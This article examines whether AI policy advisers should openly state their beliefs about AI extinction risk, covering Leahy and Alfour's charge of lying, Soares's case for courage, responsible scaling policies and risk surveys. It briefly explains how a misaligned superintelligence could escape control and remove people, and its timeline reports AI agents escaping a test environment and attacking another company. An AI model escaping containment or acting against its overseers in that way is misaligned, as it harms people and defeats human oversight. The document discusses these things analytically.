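# Whether AI policy professionals should publicly state their beliefs about extinction risk

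## Who is arguing, and about what

Some people who advise governments on artificial intelligence think that it could kill everyone, but some of them rarely say so at work. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and policy staff have argued over whether these advisers should state this belief publicly, especially to the lawmakers who listen to them. Critics call the silence misleading and self-defeating. Defenders answer that choosing which concerns to raise is ordinary politics, and that it helps advisers keep the influence they need to get safety measures adopted.

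Suppose an adviser at a think tank puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 25%. She has half an hour with a legislator and spends it on AI-assisted bioweapons. She argues that a chatbot could help a terrorist make a dangerous pathogen, so companies should test their systems for this before release. She believes everything she says, but she never mentions her 25% estimate.

A critic would say that the legislator leaves with a false impression, because he will reasonably assume that the danger the adviser described is the one that worries her most. He may then back a remedy for that danger, such as a filter that stops chatbots from answering questions about pathogens, which does nothing about an AI system that nobody can control. If someone blunter later warns him about extinction, he may even count the adviser among the experts who are not worried about it. Nate Soares, president of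 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a line very like hers as an example of cowardice in a discussion of his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025).

A defender would start by pointing out that the legislator can act on bioweapons this year. If he decides the adviser is a crank, he will not see her again, and she will have no say in the next bill. The tests she asked for would also give the government the staff and legal powers it would want for dealing with extinction risk. On this view, she has deceived him no more than any lobbyist who leads with the argument that suits the listener.

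Under the critics' alternative, she could still talk about bioweapons and keep the same tone. She could add that she puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about one in four, that other people who know the field put it much lower, and that she would gladly explain her reasons.

### Insiders and campaigners

The adviser is a policy insider, meaning someone who works on AI policy in or near government, at a think tank, a funder or an AI company, and depends on access to decision-makers. Such people answer to several parties at once. A think-tank analyst answers to a director, who answers to donors. A company's policy staff speak for an employer with products to sell, and a legislative aide speaks for a politician who has to win elections.

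Access to legislators matters because they have little expertise of their own to draw on. Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that Members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents, and that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. An outsider whom such an office trusts can greatly influence what it does about AI, so losing that trust matters, whatever one thinks of the things people do to keep it.

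Four organisations appear repeatedly on the critics' side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. ControlAI briefs lawmakers on extinction risk and asks them to support regulation of the most advanced systems. Conjecture is a London AI start-up. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who then headed it, and Gabriel Alfour published an essay that accused much of the AI safety community of lying. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in 2023, protests and lobbies for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models.

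The defenders of keeping quiet have no comparable public campaign. Someone who keeps quiet about her main fear has little reason to defend that choice in print, so a good part of the public record of how insiders reason comes from their critics.

Many of the critics are also pause campaigners, who publicly argue for halting the development of more powerful AI. But someone could think a pause is unwise or impossible and still believe the adviser should have told the legislator her 25% estimate.

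### The danger in question

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. It can begin without a revolt. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing over more and more power as AI automates more of the economy (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

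Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) would exclude a catastrophe that killed billions if anyone survived. The slang term p(doom) is looser. It means a person's own probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparably bad outcome, and people disagree about what is comparable. Some count a future in which humans live on without any power over their affairs, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect quite different outcomes.

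Loss of control could end in extinction because a superintelligence might have goals that its developers neither intended nor detected. Developers train neural networks rather than writing them line by line, so they cannot read a system's goals from its code, and a system that behaves well in tests may still be pursuing the wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody around to switch the system off, so such a superintelligence would have a reason to take the resources and remove the people, and it might well have the means. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes remarks to the BBC in which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, spoke of engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks.

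Sceptics dispute every step of this, and even people who accept the earlier steps can doubt the last. Civilisational collapse does not imply extinction, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses, because a process that wrecked institutions everywhere would still need some further mechanism to reach all the survivors. An adviser can therefore fear loss of control a great deal but extinction rather less, and if she were candid, she would tell the legislator something different.

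Throughout the argument, both sides refer to the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. Insiders cite the window as a reason for holding back, and critics reply that the insiders' reticence helps to keep it narrow.

### The statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of the field, signed it, as did Bill Gates and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

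García Martínez says the statement changed how she can open a meeting with a parliamentarian. If she begins by asserting that AI poses an extinction risk, the parliamentarian asks how, and she has to prove it with little authority of her own. When she starts with the statement and hands over the list of names, the claim comes from Nobel laureates and the people who build the technology, and the conversation can turn to why they are worried. Some parliamentarians suspect the chief executives of hyping their products to attract investment. She tells them that scientists give the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks.

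The text's brevity also helped. It contains no probability, date or policy, so people who wanted a halt and people who were racing to build the next model could both sign it. An adviser can cite it without defending a probability of her own or endorsing a pause. For the same reason, a legislator can learn little from it about how likely the signatories think extinction is.

### How far the estimates differ

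The best-known figures on likelihood come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on method lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the main question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question's exact wording and gives a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the year before. The mean is well above the median because a minority give very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more, so the adviser's estimate of 25% is high but not a fringe view among researchers.

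These estimates cover more than extinction. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so nobody can tell how much of the 10% belongs to each. The sample has problems too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part in the 2023 round because many of the questions seemed to him to assume a doomer's perspective. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates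 researchers' concern.

An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. People inside the companies tend to give higher estimates. Amodei gave his on stage at an Axios conference. Others spoke on camera to the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes Palisade's interviews with current and former lab employees.

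| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | near 3% | extinction this century | IDM |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | AI going "really, really badly" | Axios conference |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | death of all humans within a decade | International Business Times |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | extinction within a decade | Los Angeles Times |
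| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | autumn 2026 | at least 10% | extinction | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | autumn 2026 | about 50% | extinction | SMARTmania |

Most of the rows measure slightly different things, and the individuals are not typical. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are overrepresented. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, was giving a personal view. Even people who have worked inside the leading companies give figures ranging from "at least 10%" to about 50%.

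Views differ partly with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

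All of these figures come from researchers and forecasters rather than policy staff, many of whom do not expect extinction at all. IDM reports on a panel of 272 experts, including policy advisers, convened by MIT researchers. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared most often among members' top three concerns, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports that Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, fears that AI will help people develop dangerous pathogens. It also reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute fears AI's use in nuclear operations and objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence.

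If Guerra told a legislator about pathogens, she would be naming the danger she singles out. If the adviser with the 25% estimate said the same thing, it would leave out a larger fear, and critics object only to that kind of silence. Outsiders cannot easily count the people who keep quiet in this way. Having the larger fear also doesn't settle what to recommend. In the latest AI Impacts survey, Portfolio reports, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about a faster global pace of development over the next five years and 34% about a slower one.

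### The dispute in dates, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: Leahy and Alfour publish their essay.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for AI developers.
- Late 2024: ControlAI begins its briefings of British parliamentarians.
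- June 2025: Soares publishes his essay on courage. In September he and Yudkowsky bring out the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents escape from a test environment and attack the AI company Hugging Face.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic. He writes, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Hubinger backs him publicly. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, says that he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as reported by Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.
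- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman agrees.
- September 2026: Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take up the prospect of AI that rapidly improves itself. Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Autumn 2026: Palisade Research releases its first twelve interviews, in which several current and former lab employees speak openly about extinction.

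## The charge that insiders hide what they believe

Before they wrote *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, their essay of October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had been discussing pauses and moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors, business peers and politicians. Leahy and Alfour report that too many of these people reasoned in the same four steps:

1. A stop to AGI progress would be great, but it is not going to happen.
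2. So I will argue for something feasible, even if it falls short of the ideal.
3. If I voice a belief that sounds too extreme, or back a policy that cannot pass, people will take me less seriously on the feasible things.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, though I will not tell outright lies.

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. The third step is a prediction about how listeners will behave, and the people who rely on it can hardly test it without stating the extreme view. Leahy and Alfour object most strongly to the fourth step. They say that hiding a belief is lying when it predictably leaves others believing something false. One commenter thought the essay would have been much better if it had said "mislead" instead of "lie", and most of the argument still holds with that change.

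The hidden belief is that in a saner world all AGI progress would already have stopped, and that without a stop there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Leahy and Alfour present these claims together, but an adviser could tell a legislator about the 10% risk and keep her views on a halt to herself, or she could believe the risk is that high and not want a halt.

### How one person's silence raises the price for the next

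Insiders usually speak of the Overton window as a limit other people have set, but Leahy and Alfour tell them "YOU ARE the Overton window". To decide whether a view is respectable, legislators look at who holds it. On AI, they look to the same researchers, funders and policy staff who are waiting for the view to become respectable.

Suppose ten advisers all privately want a halt, but each expects to lose meetings if she is the only one to say so. All ten keep quiet. When an eleventh person asks a legislator for a halt, the legislator checks with the ten, who all talk about testing and reporting rules, and concludes that the eleventh is an outlier. Each of the ten made a sensible choice given what the others were doing, but together they created the narrow range of opinion that they give as their reason for holding back.

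Leahy and Alfour say this happened to them. People repeatedly told them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community did not want to stop. Leahy and Alfour took that community to mean the people around Open Philanthropy, then a large funder of AI safety work. They call the silence a defection because it makes speaking out harder for anyone who tries.

They want people to speak together, starting at the top. Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research non-profit, would first state both parts of the belief in a press release. Safety staff at the AI companies would then repeat it publicly, followed by the company leaders who agree. All of these people could then openly coordinate against whoever keeps racing. The essay puts particular responsibility on leaders, funders and an organisation's first ten employees, because people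 lower down copy them.

Leahy and Alfour concede that people who speak plainly will at first make opponents and lose influence. They think candour is still worthwhile, partly because tactical silence has more side effects than the people who practise it expect, such as undercutting allies they do not know they have. They also accuse insiders of lying "for personal gain", by which they mean influence, and this is a much harsher claim about motive than their argument requires.

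The coordination argument works only if the ten advisers really agree. If six of them think careful development should continue, getting everyone to speak would reveal a split, and the halt might still be a minority position. Leahy and Alfour partly concede this, writing that some people who are pressed to state their beliefs turn out to want to keep racing.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, also criticises people who say something weaker than they believe in the hope of making the real claim acceptable to say later. He agrees with Leahy and Alfour that this is a mistake, but his reason is that such people overrate their ability to steer public opinion. That is in some tension with Leahy and Alfour's picture of the Overton window, because if insiders cannot steer it by keeping quiet, it is less clear that they could move it on schedule by speaking up.

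### Why responsible scaling policies became the main example

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's commitment to tie further development to safety measures at set levels of capability. "Scaling" means training larger models with more computing power. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and if a model reaches one of the set levels before the required protections are in place, the company is supposed to pause.

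Anthropic's 2023 policy numbered these levels. Particular test results would move the company to the third, ASL-3, where it had to secure its models well enough that criminals, for example, would be unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Before scaling beyond ASL-3, the company had to define the fourth level and say how it would test for it.

Leahy and Alfour complained that many safety people endorsed RSPs far more loudly than they said they privately wanted everyone to stop. Outsiders naturally concluded that the experts had found an acceptable way to continue. According to the essay, Dario Amodei then used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and ARC called its own version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The companies could cite both when Leahy and Alfour asked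 people to support a stop.

Supporters of RSPs had a reason to promote them publicly. *RSPs are pauses done right* welcomes pause campaigning for building public support but finds no coherent policy in it, and presents RSPs as a concrete first step whose success could depend on public backing. Someone who believed this would naturally talk more about RSPs than about a global halt that no government was offering.

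One commenter on the 2023 essay compared this with campaigning for a minimum wage. A person might want $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because $15 might pass. The commenter said this is dishonest only if the person misrepresents their preference for $20 elsewhere. A fair way to test the charge against particular people is therefore to look at what they have said about the policies they actually prefer.

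### What Christiano and Karnofsky wrote that month

The essay calls Christiano "the loudest silence" and says AI companies were using his RSPs to make scaling look safe. It adds that anyone could easily prove the authors wrong by publicly writing that AGI progress would stop in a saner world.

Christiano (2023) came close to doing so in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published on 24 October 2023, too late for Leahy and Alfour to have taken it into account. He wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be "pausing immediately until we were better prepared". He thought that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs could, and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

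He was also frank about how much danger would remain under the policy he favoured. He estimated that a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but he doubted the name because people could still reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being "responsible". He added that he had argued for voluntary RSPs where the likely alternative seemed to be less action rather than more.

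Christiano therefore passes the commenter's test, at least from that date. His view is also not quite the one the essay suspects him of hiding. He judged current risk low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue developing AI if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to danger. He thought a pause in the West alone, with hardware production continuing, would have ambiguous effects. Development might move to countries with laxer rules, and AI might later advance faster to make up the lost ground because more hardware would be available.

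Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, published *We're Not Ready* three days later (Karnofsky, 2023). He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and in roughly the present way. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. His preferred pause would cover hardware and algorithms as well as large models, and might last decades.

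He did not campaign for it, partly because he feared that a campaign would produce something weaker. He thought a moratorium on the largest training runs would probably be good if US legislators passed it with broad public support, but that an executive order with spotty enforcement and no limits on hardware, which the next president was likely to cancel, would be bad. He was not confident in either view. He liked RSPs because people who thought the risks were remote could support them too.

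Karnofsky's post supports the critics on one point. Several people had told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause, and in response he acknowledged that others might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to things he supported. Leahy and Alfour describe the same false impression, and Karnofsky was a senior figure at one of the institutions they complain about.

Readers who wanted a halt were not satisfied. One told him that he influenced where Open Philanthropy spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and that he and the funder had been surprisingly quiet since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Another said their views were very close to his, but wondered how much his financial ties explained his preference for RSPs.

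Commenters on Christiano's post debated how loudly someone should say such things. One reader wanted the message spread as widely as possible, since the public would hear "responsible scaling policy" and assume that pushing ahead was safe. Another objected that climate scientists would not help their cause by declaring that an end to capitalism would solve climate change, even if they believed it. This second reader still wanted everyone to be clear about what they think the risks are, so the disagreement was over whether experts should publicize a remedy they did not expect to get.

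A third reader proposed a compromise. If the people behind an RSP believe that a global pause would be ideal, they should say so in the RSP itself, in ARC's announcement of the idea and in every detailed proposal for regulation, though they need not put it in slogans. Then everyone with real influence on policy would know that these experts consider a pause ideal and doubt only that governments can achieve it. A post on a forum for people already interested in AI safety does not reach everyone with that influence. A legislator who read only the policy documents in October 2023 could easily have missed what Christiano and Karnofsky thought.

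In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its RSP and weakened the pledge to pause. If it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, it would no longer stop when its safeguards were inadequate. Christiano may still have been right to prefer an RSP to nothing, and he had said in 2023 that voluntary commitments could not replace regulation. But any legislator who took the RSP as an assurance that Anthropic would stop in time was relying on a promise the company could withdraw.

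### Ignorance or disagreement

Alfour later put the charge differently in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), writing as the originator of ControlAI's programme of briefing lawmakers directly about extinction risk. He divides political work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them to act. He argues that AI policy organisations worry so much about respectability because they treat persuasion as the hard part. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest of the four. He says most lawmakers have never heard about superintelligence or extinction risk, and once they have, they need little convincing that they want to avoid extinction.

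This bears on the third of the insiders' four steps. An adviser who repeated the case would lose credibility if legislators had already heard it and found it ridiculous, but if they have never heard it, she can only guess how much credibility she would lose. Alfour recalls that before ControlAI began its briefings, many experts warned that politicians could not hear about binding regulation, extinction risk or superintelligence, and some recommended "current issues" instead. He says they were wrong, and cites the 112 lawmakers who had backed ControlAI's campaign by the time he wrote.

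The "spectre" is his name for a pattern of incentives. A philanthropist who fears extinction can fund technical research, a programmer can join a company's safety department, and a policy graduate can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers. Each choice is easy to defend, and none involves telling a legislator about the danger. This accusation is fairer than the one about personal gain, because it does not assume that anyone means to deceive. It is also harder to refute, because nearly any work other than ControlAI's could count as avoidance.

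Commenters criticised that weakness. One argued that a good physicist should probably study how AI systems work internally, and that campaigners would have a harder time with politicians if nobody had done the technical research. Another looked up several of the Members of Parliament who had backed the campaign and found one speech on superintelligence, which discussed at length experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models. So at least one of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament was using the kind of work that Alfour treats as a diversion.

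In a further reply, a commenter accepted that information might be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but said that lawmakers would have to accept the underlying view of the danger before they passed a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour asked for a clearer account of which political actions count as real. The objection still has force because a politician can agree that extinction would be bad but doubt that AI will cause it, and that doubt will matter when a bill has costs.

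ControlAI has itself led with dangers less severe than extinction. Alfour writes that, to get its funding going, it first ran short campaigns, including one against deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), and talked about extinction as one topic among many. One commenter called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that it was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour denied misleading anyone.

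Some pause campaigners share his diagnosis. One commenter, who urged readers to join PauseAI, wrote that most policymakers have no idea what the companies' own chief executives say about the risks, or that developers don't really understand their systems. Holly Elmore, who has organised protests for a pause, puts more weight on a simple public demand. In a 2023 debate with Robert Miles, who worried that advocacy oversimplifies, she argued that campaigners must reduce their message to something people can take in. She told The Inside View, in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, that her protest at Meta drew far more press interest than she expected, and that a later protest drew less, perhaps because the conflict was harder to see. Campaigners who simplify leave out qualifications, which is different from leaving out the danger itself, as the adviser with the 25% estimate does.

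### Anthropic's public messaging

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI and was giving his own view, made this charge against Anthropic in 2026. He judges the company by its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it, and does not claim that it has never said anything alarming. By that standard, he gives Amodei little credit for estimating a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", because Amodei said so on stage only when an interviewer asked, and Anthropic has put no urgent warning on its front page. Bensinger adds that few outsiders would know what the phrase means.

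Lawmakers have heard something milder. Bensinger quotes a passage in which Amodei told them that long-term risks were abstract and distant, and that it might be best to approach them through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". Bensinger objects that someone who expects very powerful AI within years should not call its dangers distant. The passage is unusually good evidence of strategic framing because Amodei explains the choice himself. But it falls short of selective silence, because he told lawmakers that larger risks existed and why he was starting elsewhere, so they could have asked about them.

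Bensinger also draws on Ryan Greenblatt's criticism of *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay by Amodei. Greenblatt feared that people skimming it would miss that Amodei saw a substantial possibility of most humans dying. He also wished Amodei had separated what a reasonable government should do from what Amodei would recommend given limited political will. Readers could see what Amodei recommended under political constraints (the $15 in the minimum-wage comparison) but had to guess what he thought a reasonable government should do (the $20).

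Scott, defending Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, argued that both had made their worry clear, and that neither believed every strategy except a pause was hopeless, so neither had said so. Bensinger replied that he had never asked them to say that. A company can think it has a chance of making superintelligence safe, he said, and still owe the public a much louder warning. Amodei's reason for a different tone, by Bensinger's account of his essay, is that scepticism about whether anyone can solve the problem may be self-fulfilling. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slower development, which answers part of the complaint, but not the part about what he had told lawmakers earlier.

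### How much holding back is on record

Insiders rarely say that they hold back their views, and the clearest admissions are modest. A curator at the forum LessWrong, who selected Nate Soares's essay on courage for wider reading, admitted to being "at times more cautious" about stating views than now seemed right, and attributed this partly to the prevailing advice. The curator found Soares's argument only moderately convincing. In the discussion under Christiano's post, someone who had promoted tests of "autonomous replication", an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running, worried that the idea sounded like science fiction, but publicly suggested only that it not come first in a list of dangers.

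OliviaJ is a more useful source because she has worked on both sides. Soon after Leahy and Alfour's essay appeared, she and habryka talked about it in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. She had spent about half a year at Conjecture and used to make a very similar complaint, but she became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. She still agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for others, but the talk of lying and cowardice seemed off to her. The two then discussed how far to sympathise with governance people who keep some motivations and affiliations private.

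Most of the other testimony is second-hand. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour reports that one person told him they planned to go on keeping their "most relevant opinions" out of public view. Jacob Coxon's statement about Anthropic executives who express fear privately is also second-hand, though he had worked there. Leahy and Alfour say that "too many" people reasoned in the four steps, but they don't say how many people they spoke to or how they chose them.

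Reports that insiders privately hold stronger views are weak evidence of what those insiders believe, as a forum comment from October 2023 illustrates. People in AI governance had often told the writer that the pragmatists in policy supported strong regulation and were "just not allowed to say it". After seeing people in that camp dismiss ambitious proposals, the writer came to think this was probably wrong, or at least oversold. An adviser who never mentions a halt may be hiding her support for one, or she may not support it and her friends may be flattering her by saying she does.

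Bensinger ran into a similar difficulty when he concluded from a short book review that its author, Will, wasn't too worried about AI. Buck, another participant in the debate, pointed out that Will had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", and understood him to put it at perhaps 5%, a level of risk Will considered far too high. Bensinger thanked Buck for the correction. In the separate dispute over Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, he apologised for seeming to criticise all of Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom he thought had very reasonable views. If a communications specialist who follows the field closely can misjudge how worried someone is, other critics presumably do so too.

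Doubt can also keep people quiet. One reader of Alfour's 2026 essay found the arguments for doom fairly solid but kept noticing how many people thought them absurd. This reader also disliked the controls on hardware, software and perhaps privacy that a real halt would require. Someone with such doubts might say little to a legislator for no strategic reason.

Publications are no better a guide to whether insiders hide their beliefs unless one also knows what the writers believe. Alfour complains that a report on AI trends from Britain's AI Security Institute does not mention extinction risk, and calls this bad if the institute's people care mainly about that risk. Readers can easily check that the report omits the risk, but they can't easily check whether the institute's people care mainly about it.

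The public record could understate how often insiders hide their beliefs as easily as exaggerate it. A comment under *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* advises people in political outreach to read LessWrong but never to comment there under their real names, and anyone who follows that advice leaves no admission on the record. The record could also exaggerate the practice, because critics remember the conversations that annoyed them and people who have always spoken freely have nothing to admit.

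To find out how common selective silence is, a researcher would have to ask policy staff in confidence for their estimates of extinction risk and their preferred policies, then compare the answers with what the same people tell legislators. Neither Leahy and Alfour nor their critics make this comparison. They do show that some people hold back, that some of them regret it, and that at least two prominent supporters of RSPs favoured a pause in principle and said so publicly within a week of each other.

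## The case that plain speech persuades better

Leahy and Alfour accept that people who speak plainly will lose influence at first, but Nate Soares doubts that they lose much. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people in AI policy who hold back their main fear persuade fewer listeners than they would by stating it. People regularly call him an idealist who won't admit that honesty and effectiveness can conflict, and he answers with evidence about how listeners react, some of it from meetings he attended.

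At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which builds still better AI) leading to a superintelligence that wiped everyone out. The official thought it could start in as little as three years.

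Soares adds in the discussion of the essay that the other guests told him afterwards how surprised they were. They have spoken more boldly at later meetings he attended, and this seemed to him to have good effects.

The story shows that advisers can badly misjudge what a politician is ready to hear. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because this official already believed in the danger. Soares cannot share many details of such dinners, and some people tell him that officials are probably just saying what their supporters want to hear. One commenter took the anecdote as evidence about which beliefs are well received, but not about how people should voice them.

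### What Soares claims

In reply to that commenter, Soares broke his argument into numbered claims. In simpler words, they are:

1. People who are motivated by one concern, such as the race to superintelligence, often talk about another, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, perhaps because they think it is more palatable.
2. This is a grave mistake:
   - The substitute is often no more palatable than the real concern.
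   - People who voice the real concern while signalling that it is shameful and weird have not given it a fair test.
   - Time spent on the substitute is time lost for the real concern.
   - The substitute can confuse listeners who are trying to make sense of the situation.
   - It can make enemies of people who share the larger fear but dislike the milder proposals.
   - Listeners notice that something about it is insincere.
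3. Many people probably confuse "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go over badly".

An adviser who fears superintelligence may spend her half-hour with a legislator talking about bioweapons instead. If he has begun to wonder whether anyone will be able to control AI systems, she may lead him to drop the thought, since an expert has just told him that the problem is terrorists. If he already fears superintelligence but thinks testing rules will mostly burden small companies, he may oppose her bill without learning that she shares his fear. And if she returns next year to say that everyone is on track to die, he may reasonably ask why she didn't mention it before.

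The charge of insincerity is that advisers propose measures too small for the danger they believe in. Soares describes California's SB 1047 as asking only for annual safety reports, which is hardly all that someone who expected AI to kill everyone would ask for. He thinks politicians sense this mismatch even when they can't explain it. But listeners could also conclude from the mismatch that the adviser is not very worried.

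The claim about discomfort explains how intelligent people could keep holding a mistaken belief. An adviser who dreads saying "extinction" to a senator may take her dread as evidence that he would react badly. She then avoids the subject, or raises it so apologetically that the senator is embarrassed for her. Either way, she doesn't learn how he would have reacted to a confident statement. One reader of the essay reported that talking about AI danger as if ashamed had rarely if ever gone well, and that people had said it sounded like showing off rather than concern.

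But outsiders can't easily distinguish this kind of misplaced dread from caution learned through experience. An adviser who has sat through fifty meetings may know things about senators that Soares does not, and someone who enjoys being blunt could misjudge an audience too. One critic in the discussion thought it obviously false that people in politics should always describe an issue exactly as they see it, regardless of the Overton window or who is listening. The critic allowed that this might be good advice for Soares, because it suits his personality, and perhaps for many of the people they both knew.

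### A campaign that tried the milder message

In the same discussion, a campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI described trying the indirect approach. The campaigner had hoped to persuade people to support pausing AI for any reason, and that they would later accept the argument about extinction risk, just as some people go vegan for the environment and later accept the moral arguments.

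Campaigning on narrower issues such as copyright failed to recruit people. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but the material got no response. Media campaigns about copyright drew little attention. The campaigner now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does, including protests about narrower matters. When PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments from the AI summit in Seoul, its signs, speeches and comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care.

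The campaigner was replying to a newcomer who had suggested starting with lost jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, because people can already see these problems. The newcomer partly changed position after reading the account. The account supports Soares's claim that substitute messages are often no easier to accept, but the campaigner is still unsure why the copyright message failed, and artists on Facebook are very different from legislators. As far as the account shows, PauseAI also did not try the extinction message on the same group.

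### Which statements pass the test

To judge whether a statement is courageous, Soares asks whether the speaker has straightforwardly named the key issue and how dire it seems to them. Some of his examples pass:

- "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death."
- Nobody should race towards superintelligence and ideally every AI company would shut down, but I am building it because I think I will do it better than the next person. (Soares thinks the action may be a bit cowardly, but not the statement.)

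Others fail when the speaker believes that the danger is substantial:

- The danger deserves attention even if its probability is very small, because the consequences would be so large.
- In some unlikely but extreme cases these companies put civilisation at risk, so they should manage those "tail risks".

Whether a statement is candid depends on what the speaker believes, so someone who puts the danger at 1% is being candid when they say so. Soares adds that people who expect humanity to avoid disaster only because it will change course should still say that it is currently heading for disaster.

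Some people object that many advisers in Washington do care a great deal about AI-assisted bioweapons. Soares replies by asking whether the same advisers would still put bioweapons ahead of stopping the race to superintelligence if the whole world already agreed that the race was suicidal. He bets that they would not, and that they have picked the subject they think will be accepted. Advisers can usefully ask themselves this question, but people who ask it about others will mostly confirm what they already suspected.

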